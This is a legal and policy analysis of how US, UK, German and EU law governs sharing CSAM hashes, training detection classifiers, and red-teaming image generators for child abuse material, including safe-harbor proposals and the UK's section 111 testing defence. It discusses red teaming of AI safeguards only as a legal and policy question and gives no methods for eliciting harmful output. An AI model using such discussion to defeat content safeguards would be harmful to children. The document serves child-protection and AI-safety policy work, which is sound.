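NCMEC holds a huge collection of reported images but cannot return any to providers. Under section 2258C, which PolicyRisk's *Use to Combat Child Pornography of Technical Elements Relating to Reports* reproduces, it may share "elements" of a report, including hashes, other unique identifiers and web addresses, for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of letting a provider stop the online sexual exploitation of children. Providers don't have to use these elements, but if they do, they may use them only for that purpose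 and must still report what they find.

According to OpenAI, NCMEC offers separate hash lists for known CSAM, exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. Jasper notes that Google independently reviews each hash it receives before using it, because a wrong entry could lead the company to flag innocent files.

Hashes contain too little information about what an image shows to be of much use for training a classifier to recognize new images. Embeddings contain much more. Section 2258C also lets NCMEC share "any other elements provided in a CyberTipline report" that can help stop the transmission of abuse images. A company could argue that this covers embeddings in a provider's report. But the section's examples are identifiers for specific images, and a court might not extend it to training data.

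### Can the company train a classifier on what it found?

None of the three sections mentions training or testing a classifier, so a company has to argue from rules written mainly about evidence.

Its best argument rests on the REPORT Act, which lets a provider keep material beyond a year for the purpose of "reducing the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation" or preventing such exploitation. A classifier that catches new abuse images would do both, and it seems odd to let a company keep images for these purposes but not use them to build one. A simpler explanation is that investigations can take longer than a year, and keeping evidence for them also helps prevent abuse. The provision allows a provider to "preserve" the material and does not mention other uses.

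The company could also argue that training is not "unrelated" to its functions under the reporting law, since a better classifier leads to more reports. That argument would only keep it out of the exceptions to section 2258B. The company would still have to show that the basic protection, which covers reporting and preservation, applies to training. Building a tool to search for abuse images is hard to describe as one of a provider's reporting responsibilities, because the law doesn't require providers to search for them.

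The limits on access are a more direct obstacle to training, because engineers do not need access to the preserved images to preserve them. Even if a computer could run the training without anyone viewing a picture, the engineers would still have to copy the files to another system or give that system access. They would also want to inspect the images the classifier got wrong. Congress explicitly allowed providers to use hashes to stop exploitation but gave no similar permission for images. The wording as a whole counts against training on the preserved files.

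Kale and colleagues suggest only that providers may sometimes train on embeddings, and say that direct access to the images would require a partnership with law enforcement or a hotline. Their source for the claim about embeddings is an article by Jasper, then a Google vice president, who wrote that the company's AI flags content "very similar to patterns of previously confirmed CSAM". This suggests that Google's classifier learned from confirmed abuse images in some way, but Jasper doesn't mention embeddings or explain what legal authority Google had. The article is evidence of what one large company does, but only weak evidence that the law allows it.

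The argument for embeddings is strongest if the company computes them when a file arrives. The software already has to process the file to calculate its hash and score, so it could save the embedding at the same time and add a label after a reviewer has judged the file. Engineers could then train a classifier on the embeddings and labels without going back to the preserved file.

An embedding that retains enough detail might, like a model's weights, count as a visual depiction and be illegal to possess. It is also unclear whether the access limits on a reported image apply to data derived from it. Even if the law allows a company to keep embeddings, those from one model are generally useless to another, so a company that replaces its model would need the original images again.

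Testing a classifier may require less access to the material than training one. A company can run its classifier on every upload and record the scores, including those for files that also match a known hash, so that its engineers see only numbers. If 1,000 uploads match in a month and the classifier flags 940 of them, its detection rate on known material is 94%. The rate for new images could well be lower, especially if the classifier was trained on the same known images. The company also can't test next month's version on the same 1,000 files without returning to the preserved copies.

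OpenAI's 2026 proposals suggest it considers existing protection inadequate. It asks states to create a safe harbor for good-faith efforts to preserve evidence and develop child protection technologies. A state safe harbor would not prevent federal prosecution for possession, and the only new federal legal protection OpenAI specifically requests is for red teaming with images.

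## Testing whether a model can produce abuse material, and legal protection for testers

A company that makes an image generator needs to know whether users could get abuse images out of it. The direct way to find out is to ask the model for one. If the safeguards hold, the tester learns only that they held against that request. A failure is much more useful to find, but the tester may have committed a crime in finding it, because the result can be a new illegal image.

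Testing a model raises a different problem from the shortage of training data. Training images already exist, and a company can sometimes leave them with a body that has authority to hold them, but a test creates a new image. Kale and colleagues read US law as barring even a hotline from generating abuse images, so a developer can't hand the test over to NCMEC, which leaves law enforcement as the remaining option.

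Testing also matters for classifiers that check a model's outputs, because they are among the safeguards being tested. Engineers can't measure a classifier's detection rate on abuse images from a particular generator unless that generator produces some, so they learn nothing about the classifier if the model refuses every request.

Early research suggests that removing the relevant pictures from the training data may not make testing unnecessary, according to Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said her team had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary, and the remaining 6% may explain it, but a company that has filtered its data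 would still want to check whether the filtering worked.

### What companies say they do

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that it is illegal to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated", and that this makes the company's safeguards harder to test and validate. The claim of illegality, like a similar one by Kale and colleagues, is somewhat broader than the statutes.

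OpenAI says it screens training data, monitors prompts and outputs, sends flagged content to trained reviewers, and studies what banned users tried to do. None of these safeguards requires staff to ask a model for abuse images. Real attempts show how offenders behave, but a company sees them only after the public has access to the model.

An Anthropic spokesperson, by contrast, told Mithani that the company's in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what the models can do. The company did not explain its methods. Its statement may not conflict with OpenAI's, because sexual exploitation material can include text, which the federal image statutes do not cover.

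In 2024, Civitai, Meta and Microsoft publicly committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. They could meet this commitment by testing substitute concepts, but OpenAI says that directly testing whether a model can produce CSAM is illegal.

Thorn limits its own red teaming, even though it ranks the practice among the most significant precautions a developer can take. David Rust-Smith, a senior machine-learning engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more if it could, but "there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. His account is better evidence that the law deters testing than a similar complaint from an AI company would be, because Thorn exists to protect children and has no image generator of its own to defend.

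Companies that do test may also worry about how the results look. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), an industry guide, warns that a higher number of harmful outputs does not always mean a more dangerous system. The company may have tested more widely. A developer that tests thoroughly could therefore appear less safe than one that barely tests.

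### Pfefferkorn's argument for a federal safe harbor

Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, the best-known advocate of legal protection for testers, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that would let AI companies red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution.

She first argues, and hardly anyone disputes, that society should encourage the major companies to make their models as safe as possible, because tens of millions of people use them every day.

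Her next premise is that safety requires prevention, which requires testing. She made this case in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok let users make sexual deepfakes of people, including children. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her as writing that companies must learn "how and why" people can manipulate their models into producing illegal content, and then close those loopholes. Redmiles's result supports this premise, because it suggests that cleaning the data doesn't replace testing the finished model.

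Pfefferkorn argues that current law does not properly distinguish a well-meaning tester from a malicious user. The federal offences support this argument because they have no exception for safety testing.

The last premise is that this legal risk makes companies test less. She told Mithani that red teamers work with "one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. The evidence is mostly statements like those from OpenAI and Thorn. Nobody has measured how much more testing companies would do under a safe harbor, and other things might also hold them back. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, agrees that the policy should change but doubts that xAI wants its model to be much safer. A safe harbor would permit testing without requiring it, so it would help most with companies that already want to test.

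Pfefferkorn points to the REPORT Act as a model for the legislation. It is a short law that passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. The comparison may be optimistic, because the REPORT Act mainly gave companies more duties, while a safe harbor would free them from some criminal liability.

### The 2022 precedent and protection without Congress

Computer security researchers used to face a similar problem. To find a weakness in a system, they often have to act as a hacker would, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, could make that a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging "good-faith security research" under the Act. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) reports that Pfefferkorn notes the change came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries and urges Congress not to wait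 for the equivalent with AI.

The precedent shows that the government can protect people who imitate criminals in order to stop them. But security researchers can often demonstrate a flaw without creating anything illegal, whereas a test that succeeds in getting an image model to produce CSAM leaves an illegal image. A safe harbor for CSAM testing would need rules for storing, reporting or destroying these images.

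Even ordinary good-faith AI research still lacks a clear safe harbor, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. Some techniques may create liability under copyright law and the anti-hacking statutes, particularly when the research isn't about security.

The Justice Department could protect CSAM testers in a similar way, by promising in a published "comfort letter" not to prosecute responsible red teaming. This would be much quicker than legislation, but the department could withdraw the letter at any time, and it would not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Because the offences in sections 2252 and 2252A have no statute of limitations, a later administration could in principle prosecute a company for tests it ran while the letter was in force, although the company would have a good argument that it had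 relied on the government's promise.

A later president could also revoke an executive order, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI within days of taking office. A government report that came out of Biden's orders had called for more research on red teaming and noted the legal barriers to testing for CSAM. An order also can't rewrite a criminal statute, so in practice it would have to work by directing prosecutors.

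Individual companies could instead negotiate private agreements with the department. Pfefferkorn objects that this does not scale. A large developer might secure an agreement, but hundreds of smaller developers and university laboratories probably could not, and the department would have to supervise each agreement separately.

### The objections

The most serious worry about a safe harbor is that someone caught with AI-generated abuse images could claim to have been testing the model's safety. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. The safe harbor would then not protect someone generating images alone at home, whatever they said about their motives.

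That limit would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who sometimes find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicize. An offender could still get hired. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring background checks, written test plans and logs of every image, and by denying immunity to anyone who takes images out of the test system.

Pixel Envy complains that AI companies often outsource what they call red teaming to workers in developing countries. An American safe harbor might cover those workers through their contracts, but it would not protect them from the law of the country where they work.

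Pfefferkorn told Mithani that there is also political opposition, because some people in Congress see protection for testers as a favor to "Big Tech", which they would rather punish. She replies that this conflicts with another common wish in Washington, to free AI companies from regulation, and adds that generating CSAM is "not a good business case for innovation". Her reply does not address the wish to punish the companies. A better answer is that a narrow safe harbor gives a company nothing to sell, and that children benefit if the model becomes safer. Congress could also protect the testing while leaving companies fully liable for releasing a model with poor safeguards.

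### Arkansas, New York and OpenAI's proposals

Some states have acted on their own. Mithani reports that Arkansas included an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. If a tester in Arkansas gets a model to produce an illegal image, the exception might prevent a state charge, but a federal prosecutor could still bring a federal charge, because a state legislature can't create a defence to a federal crime.

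Mai and colleagues list no federal or state testing exemption in the United States, which seems to conflict with Mithani's account of Arkansas. They may have overlooked the Arkansas exception, or they may have been looking for something closer to the British system, in which the government approves particular organizations to run tests.

OpenAI's April 2026 proposals ask for state and federal legal protection for testers. The proposed state safe harbor would expressly cover "safety research and red-teaming", but not negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. The proposed federal protection for image-based red teaming would involve the Justice Department. Two state attorneys general and the head of NCMEC welcomed the proposals as a whole, but none specifically endorsed a safe harbor for red teaming.

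In the same document, OpenAI also asks states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt, even if the model refuses. It mentions offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards", but red teams do this too, so a state that adopted the attempt rule without the safe harbor would put testers at greater legal risk than they face now. This matters in most of the country, since 45 states had laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025.

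OpenAI supports a New York bill called the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. OpenAI says the bill would give statutory protection to companies that report and cooperate, and to "proactive actions" to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate harmful AI-generated content. The word "classify" suggests that the bill could help with building classifiers as well as testing generators. Like the Arkansas exception, it could protect a company only from state law.

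Neither Pfefferkorn's January call for hearings nor OpenAI's April request had led to a federal exemption by November 2026, when Mai and colleagues published their survey.

### Section 111 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States by passing a law specifically about testers. British ministers gave much the same reasons for it as Pfefferkorn. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the Home Office minister wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

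The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power to authorize tests of image generators built for child abuse. In November 2025 the government widened this power to cover other harms, including advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the minister presenting the new version to the House of Lords on November 27. The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and some provisions took effect on June 29.

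Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, to make regulations that create a defence for people the Secretary of State has authorized. The section does not itself protect anyone, so a company would have to wait for the regulations and then obtain an authorization.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that Parliament must approve in draft both the regulations and any change to the list of offences. Individual authorizations do not need Parliament's approval, because the Home Office regards them as essentially contractual or regulatory and wants to be able to replace or revise them quickly. The Secretary of State may authorize officials in the Home Office or another department as well as outside organizations.

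The Act covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as police might with a model found on a suspect's computer. The other is to find out whether the technology could be used to create such material, as a developer would want to before releasing a general-purpose model.

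Prohibited material means anything that could give rise to an offence listed in section 112. A single test could break several of the main laws listed for England and Wales.

| Offence | Provision | How a test could involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 | The model produces a realistic image |
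| Possessing such photographs | Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | The tester keeps the image |
| Possessing other prohibited images of children, such as cartoons | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | The tester keeps a drawing the model made |
| Child sexual abuse image generators | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A | The tester examines a model that offenders adapted |
| Possessing a "paedophile manual" | Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | A chatbot writes advice on abusing children |
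| Making, requesting or sharing certain intimate images of adults | Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66B, 66E and 66F | The tester checks whether a model will undress a real person |
| Possessing extreme pornography | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, section 63 | The tester keeps the output |

The list also includes publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network. Some of these offences apply to text, so the defence could protect people who test chatbots as well as image generators. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists.

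The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence concerning image generators, which will make it illegal to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimized for making CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence will not criminalize ordinary AI developers. But researchers who study how offenders adapt models would have to possess those models, and the testing defence is meant to let approved organizations possess them.

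**Conditions, fees and penalties.** The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization or let the Secretary of State set them case by case. They may also let the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw permission, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. Breaking a condition could be a new criminal offence, punishable only by a fine. According to the UK government's memorandum, ministers were concerned that an authorized tester might fail badly to follow safety conditions. Losing the defence to the underlying offences would be far more serious for such a tester than a fine, but the Act leaves the regulations to settle whether that would happen.

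The British approach would guard against people posing as testers more fully than Pfefferkorn's employment test, because officials would know who the testers were before any testing began. Officials could also authorize independent laboratories that have no contract with the developer. However, developers revise models frequently, and the delay in getting new permission for each version might lead a company to test less often than it should. Broad authorizations covering a whole testing programme would avoid much of that delay.

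Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but that only gave the Secretary of State the power to make regulations. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote that the legal defence for testers was not yet operational. A British company that tested its model for CSAM that month therefore had no more protection than before the Act passed.

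Once the defence exists, it will apply only to the offences on the British lists. An American company could not rely on a British authorization for tests in California. If its London office sent images from authorized tests to California, the company would risk committing the federal offences of transporting and receiving them.

### Does the UK defence cover training a classifier?

The definition of testing fits some classifier work better than other work. Suppose a company checks whether its image generator is safe with the output classifier switched on. It requests prohibited images and records which ones the classifier blocks. This tests whether the whole system "may be used to create" prohibited material, so it fits the definition fairly well. The company could learn the classifier's detection rate on its own model's images, which American companies struggle to measure lawfully.

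Training a classifier is harder to justify under the Act. The company might want to save the images that got through and train on them. It could argue that this happens "in connection with" the test, since the purpose of finding a failure is to fix it, and ministers justified the law partly by the need to check whether fixes work. But the Act defines testing by its purpose, and training a classifier is not a way of finding out what a generator can produce. Regulations or conditions might settle this by specifying how long a tester may keep the images and what else it may do with them.

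Collecting existing abuse images to train a classifier for user uploads falls more clearly outside the definition, because the company isn't testing whether any technology can create prohibited material. The Secretary of State can change the list of offences by regulation, but not the definition of testing, so a defence for this kind of training would probably need another Act of Parliament.

### German law and the new EU ban

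In Germany, the law can push a company to test its model without clearly protecting the testers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when a provider could be liable for images that its users make. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars independently analysed a series of hypothetical cases, then resolved their differences with the help of computer scientists.

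They concluded that the user would normally be the main offender, but that the person legally responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime. German criminal law applies to individuals, so that person could be a chief executive or an independent researcher, but not the company. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, though consciously accepting the risk of abuse can be enough. Banning CSAM in the terms of use does not by itself protect a provider, and may help prosecutors show that the provider foresaw the problem.

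Good safeguards reduce the risk of liability, provided they are state of the art when the user gets access to the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend red teaming as one such safeguard, but they identify no exemption for the people who carry it out. The German provision on child abuse images exempts some acts that serve official or professional duties. A company's testers might argue that this exemption covers them, but relying on that argument without a prosecutor's agreement would be risky.

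It is unclear how often this will matter. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against an AI provider. They cite a 1998 case in which a German court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached abuse material through its internet service. A higher court overturned the ruling, but legislation did not clarify providers' legal position until 2007.

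The European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM also gives companies a reason to test. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not put a system on the market if generating CSAM is its intended purpose, or if the system could foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. A company can hardly show that its safeguards "reliably prevent" abuse images if it has never tried to defeat them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

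The ban leaves considerable room for testing before release, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system that is not yet on the market or in service (marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). This year's amendments kept that exclusion (later copy from Osborne Clarke, 2026).

After release, the legal position is less certain. The ban on using a system applies only to someone who uses it "for the purpose of generating" the forbidden material. A tester could argue that the purpose was to check the safeguards, but a regulator could reply that the tester was deliberately trying to generate an image. The ban also has an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. That phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which lets member states protect conduct with a legitimate purpose, such as scientific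 work, so whether a tester can use the defence depends on the country.

These exceptions apply only to the AI Act, so a tester in Munich whose work falls outside the EU ban could still be charged under the German criminal code. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies can therefore still ask how the ban applies to testing after release.

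## How hotlines and outside vendors build abuse-material classifiers

Anyone who holds abuse images needs their own legal authority to do so, so an AI company without that authority can't get around the law by paying someone else to hold them. The federal offences apply to "any person", and a private contract can't create an exception to a criminal statute. If the company hired a data-labelling firm to collect abuse images, the firm would be committing a crime and the company might be guilty of conspiracy.

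Even working on a court case doesn't give someone that authority. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld a $300,000 award to two girls after a lawyer edited stock photographs of them into sexual pictures. He was an expert witness for people accused of child pornography offences, and he used the pictures as exhibits to show how hard it is to tell real images from virtual ones.

### Who may hold, train on and generate the images

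Kale and colleagues include a table of what the public, AI developers, hotlines and law enforcement may each do. It omits outside vendors and doesn't give a statute for each answer. The version below adds both.

| Who | Hold images | Train on them | Generate new ones | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Yes | Yes | No | Section 2258D, which protects its CyberTipline work and its efforts to identify victims |
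| IWF | Yes, in the UK | Yes, in the UK | Not at present | British defences for legitimate reasons and for preventing crime |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Kale and colleagues | General powers to hold evidence |
| A vendor designated by NCMEC | Yes, for NCMEC's work | Probably, for NCMEC's work | No | Section 2258B, as amended by the REPORT Act |
| Any other vendor | No | Not directly | No | None |

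Section 2258D of Title 18 bars most lawsuits and criminal charges against NCMEC that arise from running the CyberTipline or identifying victims. In 2018, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, Congress added a reference to NCMEC's mission to "reduce online sexual exploitation of children and prevent future victimization". The section doesn't mention classifiers, but training one to sort incoming reports fits that mission well.

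None of the federal offences expressly exempts police, but nobody seriously disputes that officers may hold abuse images under their general powers to seize and keep evidence. It is less clear whether they may use the material to build tools. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out the rule that a police force may use hashes and similar data from NCMEC only in its official duties of investigating child exploitation and preventing further abuse. A classifier for the force's own investigators easily meets that condition, but one built for an AI company might not.

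The claim that police may legally generate abuse images has the weakest support, because it depends on courts reading the offences as not applying to officers on official business. Kale and colleagues add that, even if the law allows it, police may lack the money or technical skill to train classifiers or test models.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) operates under British law, which is more flexible about possession than American law. A person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they had a "legitimate reason" for having it, and a separate defence covers copying that is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Genuine research can count as a legitimate reason, but courts treat the claim sceptically and decide only after someone has been charged. The IWF is much safer because police and prosecutors have formally recognized its role. Neither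 the defences nor this recognition would protect an American company that received images from the IWF.

Mithani describes NCMEC as the only group that the federal government has authorized to handle CSAM. Police can handle it too, but the claim is nearly true of private organizations, so an American vendor has few possible partners.

### Hash lists

The simplest lawful arrangement is for a hotline to keep the images and share only their hashes, as NCMEC does. Police may not give reported images back to providers either, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

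Britain has a similar system. *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, found that about 200 organizations worldwide use the IWF's hashes and other lists under agreements with it. The software company Videntifier combines hashes from the IWF, NCMEC and Canada's child protection centre, so it can recognize known files without storing them.

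Even hashes can be hard for a small company to obtain. The photo-journal website Blipfoto struggled with the cost and the cybersecurity requirements. In a pilot with the IWF, the software company Cyacomb supplied a tool that ran on Blipfoto's systems and checked uploads against the hash list, so Blipfoto never had to handle the list.

Access to the images is much rarer. British police keep their images in a national database, the Child Abuse Image Database. The DSIT review drew on 13 interviews and 9 survey responses, and the companies interviewed generally found government data hard to access. Only one specifically mentioned working with the police. One company described a cross-border project that needed legal reviews, data protection assessments and several access agreements before any data could move.

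### Running the training where the images are

A vendor can help to train a classifier on images it may not hold by sending its software to an organization that may hold them. The work could go as follows:

1. The vendor writes the training code and checks that it runs, using lawful pictures.
2. The hotline or police force runs the code on its own computers, using its own images and labels.
3. It sends back the trained model and some summary numbers, such as the detection rate, but no images.
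4. The vendor studies the numbers, changes the code and asks for another run.

The vendor never possesses the images, and none of its staff open them. It receives the model's weights, but a classifier's weights don't fit the legal definition of an image well. The data holder needs suitable computers and people to run them, which a small hotline may not have.

*Detecting Sexually Explicit Content in the Context of the Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2023) describes tests that researchers in Poland ran on images the public had reported through an online tool. The researchers could not take the images away, so they ran every test remotely on an isolated server. Kale and colleagues cite the paper as an example of controlled access.

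Federated learning applies the same principle to many data holders. Each trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The DSIT review describes an experiment with harmful Twitter posts in which a model trained this way was about as accurate as one trained on pooled data. Anyone could lawfully read those posts, so the researchers could examine the model's mistakes in a way that a vendor working with abuse images could not.

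Criminal trials already have a related arrangement. Under 18 U.S.C. 3509(m), abuse images used in a case must stay with the government or the court. The judge must not let the defence copy them if the defendant, the defence lawyers and any proposed expert witness have ample opportunity to examine them at a government facility. Congress has therefore accepted that outsiders with a good reason can study this material without taking it away. But section 3509(m) applies only to criminal proceedings, so it doesn't let an engineer into a police laboratory to improve a classifier. It also lets a defence expert look at the images, which an engineer can't do in remote training.

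### Supervised access and NCMEC's vendors

Kale and colleagues write that hotlines can give "scoped, secure access" to other institutions building detection technology. They don't explain how this access would comply with criminal law. An engineer who logs in to a hotline's server and opens an abuse image could be committing the access offence.

Section 2258D of the federal criminal code protects NCMEC's agents as well as its employees, so an engineer working under NCMEC's direction might qualify. The REPORT Act of 2024 offers clearer protection to vendors that NCMEC has "contractually retained and designated" to support its work with companies, police and others to reduce abuse images online, which includes running the CyberTipline.

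Congress was mainly concerned with storage. Techdirt's *The REPORT Act* (2024) reports that cloud companies had refused to work with NCMEC because they feared prosecution for hosting CSAM. Techdirt expected the change to let NCMEC use better tools, including classifiers. Thorn also expected it to let NCMEC's vendors store and transfer the material more efficiently.

A vendor that stores or transfers these images has five security duties. It must:

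- secure the images in line with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework;
- minimize the number of employees who may be able to access them;
- use end-to-end encryption, or something equivalent, for storage and transfer;
- undergo an independent cybersecurity audit every year;
- promptly fix any problems the audit finds.

These duties make it harder, but not impossible, to train a classifier. The computer has to decrypt each image before the model can learn from it, and the vendor can't give a large engineering team access to the files.

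A vendor's protection is also easier to lose than the one Congress gives to providers. A company loses either protection if it commits intentional misconduct or acts for an unrelated purpose, but a vendor also loses its protection through "negligent conduct". A careless mistake with a training set could therefore expose the vendor to a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

An AI company might try to become one of NCMEC's vendors in order to train its own classifier. NCMEC would have to hire it for NCMEC's work, for example to build a model that sorts incoming reports. If the company then wanted to use the same model on its own chatbot, it could argue that this also reduces abuse images online, but a prosecutor could answer that building a commercial product was an unrelated purpose. A written agreement with NCMEC about who may use the model would help, though it wouldn't bind a court.

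### How Thorn builds its classifier

Thorn is the best-documented supplier. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads its data science work and co-wrote the paper by Kale and colleagues, described Thorn's training data in Forensic Focus' *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*. Some came from NCMEC's CyberTipline and some from other partners, including "organizations with the legal right to house CSAM".

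Thorn stores benign training data in ordinary cloud storage, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Mithani reports that Thorn relies on authorized partners to store and review CSAM. This suggests that Thorn's code runs where the partners keep the images, as in the remote arrangement described above, although some of its engineers may also have supervised access.

The classifier sorts files into three groups: CSAM, pornography and benign. Thorn regularly retrains it on new examples of abuse and on its mistakes. Portnoff mentions two kinds of mistake, labelling adult pornography as CSAM and labelling CSAM as adult pornography. Both are mistakes about age, which is often the hardest thing to judge from a picture.

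The law makes it harder for Thorn to learn about abuse images its classifier misses than about false positives. When the classifier flags a lawful picture, a reviewer at the customer's company sees the error, and AWS says users can submit these false positives for retraining. A customer that finds an abuse image the classifier missed can't safely submit it, because sending it to Thorn would mean knowingly distributing it. The customer can report the image to NCMEC, and it may eventually become training data there.

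The same problem arises when the classifier is right. *AI CSAM Classifier*, published by Safe Online, a fund that gave Thorn $1 million over four years, says the classifier learns when a moderator confirms a flag, but doesn't explain how the confirmed image gets from the moderator to the training set. Reporting through NCMEC is the obvious lawful way to get it there.

David Rust-Smith, the Thorn engineer who described the legal uncertainty around red teaming, told Mithani that depending on outside partners "limits the velocity" of the work. If a new version of a classifier caught fewer images than the last one, an engineer at Stripe could open the missed cases that afternoon and notice, say, that most were dark or blurred. Thorn's engineers have to wait for a partner's staff to look at the images and report back, and it's difficult to know what to ask the staff without seeing what went wrong.

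### What Thorn sells, and what Google and Hive offer

Customers use the classifier through a product called Safer. They can run it on their own systems or send files to Thorn's servers, according to Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection*. They receive a label and can choose a precision level. Precision is the share of flagged files that are harmful, so a higher setting sends fewer innocent files to reviewers but misses more abuse.

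Running the classifier in-house is legally simpler because no uploads leave the company. If the company uses Thorn's servers, it sends each file before anyone knows what the file shows, so the company isn't knowingly distributing CSAM. It should not send Thorn's servers a file in which a reviewer has already recognized abuse.

For videos, Thorn's software picks out visually distinct scenes and the image classifier scores each one. Thorn has also added labels that describe what a suspected image shows, so reviewers can deal with the most severe cases first. It developed the labels with support from a technical community at INTERPOL, the international police organization.

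Hive, a company that sells AI services, is only a limited alternative to Thorn. Kowatek's *Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse* (2024) reports that Hive and Thorn jointly announced a model for finding unknown CSAM, as an extension of Thorn's Safer. The training data again came partly from the CyberTipline. A company that bought this model from Hive to check Thorn's results would probably be running the same classifier twice.

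Google offers a separate system, the Content Safety API, which assigns images and videos a priority for review. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a higher priority means that a file is more likely to be CSAM. Smaller companies can use Google's classifier, but it's unclear whether they could lawfully build one the same way, because Google hasn't explained its legal authority for training on confirmed abuse images.

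Portnoff said on the podcast Pondering AI that a company wanting to find CSAM in its training data needs the knowledge and access to build a detector, the budget to hire a vendor, or the relationships to obtain hash lists. Hiring a vendor is the realistic choice for almost every company that wants to find new images.

### How well the classifiers work

The figures that Thorn and its funder, Safe Online, publish measure how much the software is used, not how accurate it is. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) reports that Thorn processed 112.3 billion images and videos in 2024 and helped customers identify 4,162,256 suspected CSAM files, or about 1 file in 27,000. That total includes matches against Thorn's database of 76.6 million hashes, so it doesn't show how many files the classifier found. An earlier total from Safe Online is for the classifier, which had screened 1.9 billion files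 and detected more than 300,000 "potential" abuse images.

Neither total gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many abuse images the software missed. They don't give a false positive rate either, since "suspected" and "potential" files may be harmless. A false positive rate of 0.1% across 112.3 billion files would produce about 112 million false alarms, far more than the 4.2 million files Thorn counted. Perhaps the classifier checked only some of the files or used a very strict threshold, or Thorn left out flags that reviewers had rejected.

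Thorn also describes a case at the photo-sharing site Flickr, where a single flag led to the discovery of 2,000 previously unknown abuse images and the rescue of a child. The case is good evidence that the classifier can find new material and that doing so matters, but it doesn't show how often the classifier fails.

The Polish researchers published results from their own test, in which their best classifier was right about 90% of the time on images that people had reported. An ordinary website has a much larger share of harmless pictures, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise there. It also doesn't show how well Thorn's or Google's product works.

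A customer could try to measure a commercial classifier for itself, with mixed success:

| What the customer wants to know | Can it find out? |
|---|---|
| How often the classifier flags harmless files | Yes, from its own lawful files |
| What share of flags are correct | Yes, if trained reviewers check the flagged uploads |
| How many known abuse images it catches | Partly, from uploads that also match a hash |
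| How many new abuse images it catches | No |
| Whether it works equally well for children of different ages and ethnicities | No |

Testing a classifier on hash-matched images overstates its accuracy if it was trained on the same images, and a customer can't check for this overlap because it has no list of what is in the vendor's training set.

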